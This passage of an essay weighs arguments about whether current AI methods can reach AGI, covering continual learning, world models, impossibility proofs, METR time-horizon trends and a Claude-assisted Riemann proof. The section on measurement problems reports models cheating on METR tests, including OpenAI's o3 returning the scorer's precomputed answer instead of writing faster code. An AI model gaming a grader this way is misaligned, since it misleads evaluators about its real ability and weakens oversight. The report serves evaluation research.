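Defenders of LLMs can answer that a model has two ways to learn. Training changes its weights and takes a great deal of data. But a model can also learn from its context without changing its weights, and this may take very little data. Astra, for example, learned the games in fewer moves than people did.

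This answers the claim that LLMs can't learn a new task quickly, but not the claim about lasting learning. Astra kept its knowledge of a game in its notes and stored reasoning, and to replace an employee it would have to retain knowledge this way for months. Someone who has worked in an office for a year knows which client hates email and which figures in the monthly report are usually wrong, and has never written most of this down. A model could store such things in files and look them up, but it isn't known whether that would work as well as human learning with ten thousand of them. The 37-point gap between the harnesses shows that performance depends heavily on how the storage is done. Long-term memory storage was also a weakness in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-5 scored zero, although that result is a year old. Sutton and Karpathy's complaint has therefore held up better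 than the complaints about reasoning.

### The physical world

LeCun's main objection to LLMs is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He supports this by comparing a child's visual input with an LLM's training data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. The text used to train a large LLM contains about as much data and would take a person many thousands of years to read.

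The number of bytes in the calculation greatly overstates how much there is to learn from sight, because most of what reaches the eye is almost identical to what reached it a moment before. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this data and still grow up with general intelligence. They have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so LeCun could still be right that a mind needs some direct experience of the world, but the quantity of visual data can't be the reason.

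LeCun wants to build systems around a world model, which predicts the results of the system's actions. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so his systems predict a compressed description that leaves out such details. In June 2025, while he was still at Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories it had never seen, it could pick up unfamiliar objects and move them in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Meta also published a test with pairs of videos that are the same until something impossible happens in one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People found the impossible video easily, while most of the AI models did little better than guessing.

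LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models, so he now has a financial interest in the argument. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Google has released its own world model, Genie 4, which generates simulated 3D environments for training robots and software agents. If such a model became part of an AGI, LeCun and his opponents would probably disagree about whether it counted as a new method.

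One of his predictions has clearly failed. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that no LLM, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about such situations. Text evidently contains much more about the physical world than he thought, if only indirectly.

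Machines can still answer questions about a table much more easily than they can clear one. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have spent many years and enormous amounts of data on self-driving cars. His comparison leaves out the 17 years the teenager has already spent watching things move. By 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in American cities, which many sceptics had thought was a distant prospect. But the taxis drive in areas that the company has mapped in detail, and staff can advise them remotely in situations their software can't handle. They show that a machine can drive, but they aren't evidence that it can learn to drive as a teenager does.

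Housework is further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it was slow and often made mistakes. A robot that could do this reliably in any home would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. The lack of such a robot matters more if one's definition of AGI includes physical work.

### Expert feats and elementary mistakes

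Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that lie among their training examples and badly on cases that lie outside them. In 1998 he demonstrated this with a very simple network trained to copy binary numbers. During training it saw only even numbers, which all end in 0. People who see a few such examples assume that the rule is "copy the number" and apply it to odd numbers too. The network copied the earlier digits of an odd number correctly but gave 0 as the last one. The part of the network responsible for the last digit had never been trained to output a 1, and it could not use what the other parts had learned.

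Modern LLMs can easily copy an odd number, but Marcus thinks they have the same weakness on a larger scale, hidden by training data so vast that few questions fall outside it. If so, a model should fail unpredictably whenever a question is unusual enough, however clever it otherwise looks. The kiwi question and the river crossing fit this prediction well, but the ARC-AGI-3 games fit it badly, because their designers worked hard to make them unlike anything in the training data.

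Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 with ConceptARC, a benchmark of puzzles in Chollet's format grouped under 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Someone who has grasped a concept should solve most of the puzzles in its group. People got about 91 per cent right, while GPT-4 managed at most about a third. Two years later, Mitchell and others repeated the exercise with reasoning models and asked them to state the rule they had used. Some models now matched or beat people's accuracy when the grids came as text, but their rules relied on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, more often than people's did. Mitchell's warning that a right answer doesn't prove an understanding of the concept therefore still stands. Puzzles in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer would test that warning.

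By late 2026 the contrast between AI's strengths and weaknesses had become extreme. In the same issue of his newsletter that reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad at" writing. A week later, *AI #197* described OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. These are one commentator's judgements, but he uses the models every day and thinks AI is dangerously powerful, so he has no reason to play down what they can do.

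*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and software can check whether an answer is exactly right. Mathematics meets both conditions, since a program can check every line of a formal proof. Writing good prose meets only the first, because no program can tell whether a paragraph is worth reading. This explanation fits the pattern that Mowshowitz describes and also predicts where progress will be slow. The paper also claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field, but this seems wrong, since an excellent barrister with no medical training would reason poorly about a set of blood tests.

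People's abilities are uneven too, but users have to check an LLM for basic skills, such as simple counting, that they could take for granted in a mathematics professor. This makes it harder to hand over a whole job to an LLM than its best results would suggest.

Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* predicted that progress would stall, which was badly wrong. Its complaint that deep learning systems are unreliable has held up better. Developers have fixed many of the specific mistakes that Marcus has publicised over the years, but he replies that they fix the examples without fixing the underlying cause. Critics could settle this by describing a type of mistake publicly, keeping the test questions secret, and trying them on each new model. The ARC-AGI benchmarks do roughly this, and models have improved on questions that their developers could not have seen in advance.

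### What researchers thought in 2025

The best-known evidence that experts doubt current methods is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

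Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People in companies are more likely to have used the strongest unreleased models, but they also have more to gain from optimism, so it is hard to say which way the imbalance distorts the result.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the result as scepticism about language models, but the question was about scaling up all current approaches, not improving them. Someone who expects AGI within five years, after one new idea about memory, could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Hassabis's public statements would fit that answer quite well.

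The 24 researchers who wrote the report gave reasons similar to those of the critics. They thought current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continually, lacked a structured memory of past events, and were weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the real world. ARC-AGI-2 came out in the same month, when the best models solved about 3 per cent of it. Some respondents may have changed their minds since, especially about planning. They would have less reason to change their minds about continual learning, where the evidence has changed least.

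## Can it be proved that machine learning will not produce AGI?

A mathematical proof would not go out of date when a better model appears, as test results do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody could, in a realistic amount of time, use machine learning to produce a machine that thinks like a person. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so such a machine is possible in principle.

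### The learning problem

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia's job is much easier than a real developer's. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves like a person is guaranteed to exist. The main restriction is that the finished program must fit in the available memory.

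Van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how much detail a situation contains. They count only some of the possible behaviours as human-like in a given situation. Ingenia's program A succeeds if, for a randomly chosen situation s,

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like, and ε is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance.

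Suppose two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, so a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time. A program has to beat that by a margin, which may shrink as n, the length of the situation in bits, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 bits long, a program that was right 25.01 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast either.

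A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. If the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, the method soon becomes too slow to use as n grows. The table shows how long n³ and 2ⁿ steps would take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
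| 30 | 27 millionths of a second | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.7 thousandths of a second | 39 billion years |

Better hardware hardly helps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more bits of input in the same time, because each extra bit doubles the work and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A text message of 100 characters takes up about 800 bits.

### How the proof works

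The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human thought. The task is to examine a supply of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and decide which of two cases is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

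These possibilities are so far apart that it seems easy to tell them apart. But a perfect program could be any one of an enormous number of short programs, and knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone find it. Van Rooij and colleagues take from work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 that the problem is intractable. They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour from examples.
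2. Give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If not, there is very probably no perfect program.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Ingenia has no fast method.

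The claim of impossibility depends on the assumption that no fast method exists for "NP-hard" problems, which almost all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Perfect-vs-Chance is one of these problems. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which people have sought for decades without success.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general human capacity such as language. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" that will turn out to be wrong in exponentially many situations, and say that anyone who finds one convincing hasn't tested it critically enough. They argue that developers couldn't get round this by building one capacity at a time, because if they could build the parts and join them quickly, they would have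 a fast way of building the whole.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of what people do. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on those examples. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

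Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. It is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from examples. The proof allows the examples to come from either source, although nobody has shown that human behaviour is anything like a hash function.

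Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that machines can't learn to classify these photographs, though neural networks could do this by 2012. It would even show that machines can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

He also compares the proof with a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition offers alternatives, such as "Ann comes or Bob stays at home". SAT is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when no condition has more than two alternatives, so it is a mistake to conclude that a particular list is hard just because SAT is. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly show that some patterns of behaviour are too hard to learn, but not that the human pattern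 is one of them. The argument from the no-free-lunch theorem had the same weakness.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps, and that a machine given these steps may learn the algorithm much more easily. Some patterns would still be impossible to learn, for example messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. But another person couldn't predict these messages either, so this is no obstacle to AGI.

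The theorem therefore holds if one reads it as a claim about a method that must learn every pattern a computer can quickly generate. Guerzhoy accepts the proof on that reading, but notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't feasibly be learned from examples. The conclusion about AGI does not follow. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and human behaviour may still be too hard to learn for some other reason. To prove that, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to show that no learning method happens to suit it, as some kinds of neural network suit photographs.

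Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. This is hard to reconcile with the performance of language models. Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token in human-written text a probability of about one in seven, although it had tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Success at one length doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer. But the theorem doesn't establish at what length the difficulty becomes a problem, and that could be far beyond any situation a person ever has to deal with.

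Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Most definitions of AGI require human-level results, which a system could achieve in ways that no person would. The difference matters more to psychologists, because a system that gets human results in an inhuman way may be a bad model of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues care at least as much about this as about AGI, and their warning to psychologists is reasonable even without the theorem.

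If the proof had worked, it would have applied to all machine learning from examples of human behaviour, including future methods. It would not have ruled out an AGI built by copying the wiring of a brain, because the wiring would provide information that examples of behaviour don't.

### The brain as a complex system

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the claim of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible on any computer. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system such as a human being. They regard the mind as physical, and think most of nature, including the weather and a shaken bottle of water, is also impossible to model adequately.

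Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 20 rounds is about £265. But a typical player, with ten good rounds and ten bad ones, has only about £35 left. A few lucky players account for the high average.

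Someone who knew only the crowd's average would therefore be badly wrong about what usually happens to one player. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a more serious version of this problem. A system that does well on its training data is reliable only if later cases come from the same distribution, but people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history. They conclude that no sample of past human behaviour can be adequate.

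This argument turns distribution shift from a practical problem into a supposed law. But it shows only that good results in training don't guarantee good results later, not that later results will be bad. Meteorologists have no perfect model of the atmosphere, and small errors in their measurements grow quickly, but their forecasts for tomorrow are usually good. People have no guarantee either, yet an experienced nurse can often cope with a disease that didn't exist when she trained.

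Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can cope with complex processes, and they define intelligence partly as the ability to respond well to such processes without preparation. Some physical systems can therefore deal with a complex world without a complete model of it, so Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason why a machine could not.

Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, replies to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), focusing on the word "cannot". The word could mean that we have no mathematical methods at present for modelling complex systems, which Rapaport calls the Epistemic Cannot, or that there can never be any, which he calls the Logical Cannot. He argues that the book asserts the Logical Cannot but supports it only with evidence for the Epistemic Cannot.

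The book's example of mathematical impossibility is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no proof of this kind for complex systems. The book instead relies on the opinions of great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics. Rapaport suggests that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, someone could have argued in the same way that a mathematical understanding of motion was out of reach.

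Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works internally, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation. The results don't have to be perfect, because people's aren't. The book says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport thinks it is enough for them to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He adds that the book's examples of complex systems include steam engines, which engineers have been building for centuries.

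In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for a human brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew both. Their claim is a good answer to anyone who plans to simulate a brain particle by particle, but a poor one to developers of LLMs, who don't write down equations for the brain or for conversation. It also brings their argument closer to the practical impossibility that Rapaport said was all they had shown. To explain why better mathematics won't help, they write that "we do not think" the human mind can create it, which is an opinion, not a proof.

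Some of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims can be checked. In a passage of the book that Rapaport quotes, they write that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT came out in the same year as the book, and current chatbots manage this in a great many conversations, though not all. In 2026 they predicted that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra had solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier. Those games have fixed rules, so they are much simpler than the environments they have in mind, but the result is still evidence against the prediction as they worded it.

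Landgrebe and Smith draw a conclusion about all machines, but most of their reasoning is about machines that learn from a sample of past data. Rapaport thinks this reasoning shows, at best, that neural networks trained on statistics won't reach AGI by themselves, and he would like to combine them with hand-written rules for common sense. Even this narrower conclusion would need evidence about how well such networks perform when conditions change. Landgrebe and Smith cite flawed benchmarks with leaked answers, but they concede that a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing.

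### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out a machine with a human mind. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving truths of arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, whatever the rules are, so the mathematician can't be a machine that follows any such rules. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can imitate. The standard objection is that Gödel proved only that the sentence is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. Nobody could be expected to know this about rules complicated enough to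 describe a human mind, and even experts make mistakes about much simpler ones. In 1902, Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the logical foundation for arithmetic that Gottlob Frege had spent years building.

If this argument worked, it would apply to every machine that computes, however it was built. Even then, it might not rule out AGI. A system that could do everything a well-educated adult can do, except recognise the truth of certain sentences about its own rules, would still meet most definitions of AGI.

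### Possible in principle, but not this way

The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, uses physics to argue the opposite. He argued in 1985 that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any finite physical system to any desired precision. A brain is a physical system, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. In a 2012 essay for Aeon, Deutsch wrote that AGI must therefore be possible, but that the field had made no progress towards it.

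Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, whereas Deutsch says he proved it from quantum theory. Both are partly right, because the proof is only as good as the physics it starts from, and physicists still have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Penrose looks for his uncomputable process in that missing theory. But there is no good evidence that the brain uses such a process, so Deutsch's argument gives a strong reason to think that AGI is possible, though no reason to think that it is near. The argument implies that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it or how much computing power it would need, and van Rooij and colleagues could accept all of it.

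Deutsch bases his objection to current work on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, not by extrapolating from what they have observed. For example, Deutsch saw thousands of dates in years that began with "19" before he saw one in a year that began with "20". Simple extrapolation would have predicted "19" for ever, but the year 2000 didn't surprise him because he understood how calendars work. He thinks that an AGI would have to create new explanations, that nobody knows how people do this, and that finding out will take a breakthrough in philosophy. He argues that training a system to extend patterns or earn rewards will no more produce an AGI than building a skyscraper taller will make it fly.

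This part of Deutsch's case applies only to current methods, and it is not a proof. It assumes that a system trained to extend patterns can't learn to make and criticise guesses. But reasoning models find proofs by trial and error in a way that looks quite like what Popper described, and they learned to do this through training to predict text and earn rewards. Deutsch can reply that a proof is not an explanation and that people still choose most of the problems. It is harder for him to explain why evolution could produce intelligence without a theory of it.

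In September 2025 Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that he would.

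## Why do many researchers expect AGI soon?

If no proof rules AGI out, the next thing to examine is how fast AI is improving and whether it can go on doing so. The case for expecting AGI within a few years goes roughly like this:

1. General methods that exploit more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise, and developers keep adding computing power.
2. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is growing exponentially.
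3. AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, so progress should continue at this rate or get faster.
4. Within a few years, therefore, AI systems will be able to do most of what skilled people can do at a computer.

Many well-informed people have also brought their forecasts forward, though largely for these same reasons.

### General methods and computing power

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and someone overtakes them with general methods, search and learning, which keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching. Speech recognition programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract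 lost to statistical methods, which later lost to neural networks. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' own insight mattered less than they had hoped.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people still supply a good deal of the insight. For example, people designed the neural networks that took over image recognition so that they could recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture, without having to learn that ability.

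Sutton's own complaint about LLMs leads to a more awkward objection. If LLMs depend on human knowledge in the form of text, systems that learn from their own experience could overtake them in the same way, and his lesson would support whatever comes after LLMs.

The lesson also doesn't imply a date for AGI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading models was growing at least fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years, which nobody could afford at prices near today's. General methods may keep outperforming other methods, but growth in computing power could slow before they reach AGI.

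### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in 40 minutes.

METR chose length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than finding the skill or knowledge for any one step, as it explains in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collected software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, and timed people with the relevant expertise. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of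 the human time. One can write the curve as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 94 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. These figures are close to the real ones for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, and the model's 80 per cent horizon is about four hours.

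| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, so the rise in 2025 was slightly smaller than the table shows.

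On 20 November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

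### What the trend implies

The doubling time depends on the years one includes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR counted only models since 2024 and got about three months (89 days). Faisal gives a figure of 3.6 months, from the November update.

Starting from a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the horizon has to double twice to reach a working month of 160 hours. If β is 1, a model needs a 50 per cent horizon of four working months to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time, which takes two more doublings.

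| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80% | 4 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 99% | 8.6 | July 2029 | September 2031 |

At 50 per cent success, a doubling time of four months rather than seven changes the date by only half a year. The required reliability matters more, since raising it from 50 to 99 per cent adds more than two years on the faster trend and nearly four on the slower one. The bottom row is the least certain because METR's method works best near the middle of the curve, and this row assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from there.

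### Problems with the measurement

The series is least reliable for the longest tasks. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it used before November. If a model can do nearly all the tasks, the tests can't show where its limit is. The longer tasks in the new version help, but paying skilled people to spend weeks on a test is expensive, and having several people do the same one costs even more.

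Models also cheat, and METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it detected many cases in its tests of GPT-5. METR had earlier described how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster piece of code, found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR can count such an attempt as a failure only if it notices the cheating. Doing so can also underestimate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly.

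Software tasks with a clear right answer may not represent other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people read far too much into such a test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) checked some other areas and found that in mid-2025 the horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing about as fast. Self-driving was improving more slowly.

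Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Extending the tasks a model can complete from one hour to two may take much more or much less improvement than extending them from one month to two. This is a good reason to distrust claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially. It is less of a problem for predicting when a model will complete month-long tasks, because that question is already about time, but it does mean the trend could speed up or slow down. People who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so horizons might grow faster once models can reliably correct their own mistakes. They might also stall if long projects require the lasting learning that current models lack.

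### Real work

Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, thinks the charts are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their researchers give to AI. He calculates that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

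Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the particular code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave METR's chart too optimistic by a factor of three or four.

Naam also argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents finished on their own in March and October, and these figures seem to complicate that claim. The lower half of this table comes from fitting METR's curve to the figures, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

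| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changes. The calculation is rough because it uses only two numbers for each month and extends the curve to much shorter tasks, but the 17-minute result is close to Naam's own figure for OpenAI. Agents apparently became much better at long tasks while still failing about one in five short ones. An assistant that got one in five 15-minute jobs wrong would need constant checking, even if its best work was impressive.

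Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents also have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and their work can contain serious mistakes even when it looks finished.

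Other tests from November found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

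These results are the best objection to the second premise. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as it could for most of METR's original tasks. The trend in those tasks is real, but it may be weak evidence of when models will be good at deciding which research is worth doing.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI's clearest contributions to research have been in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

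A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone also has to check that it is the right statement. The checkers did this by comparing it with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they also ran the proof through several independent programs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis, but only for one family of functions related to zeta.

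Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his account of Claude's part of the argument might make no sense.

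IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its usual conditions include publication and a two-year wait, but its president points out that the rules date from before AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand.

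The alchemists never had this kind of evidence. Someone outside the field of AI set the problem long before computers existed, and anyone can check the answer. Anthropic went public in the same week and had strong reason to want good news, but its motives don't affect whether the proof is valid. The result also came much earlier than expected. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently predicted that the hypothesis would remain unproven until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

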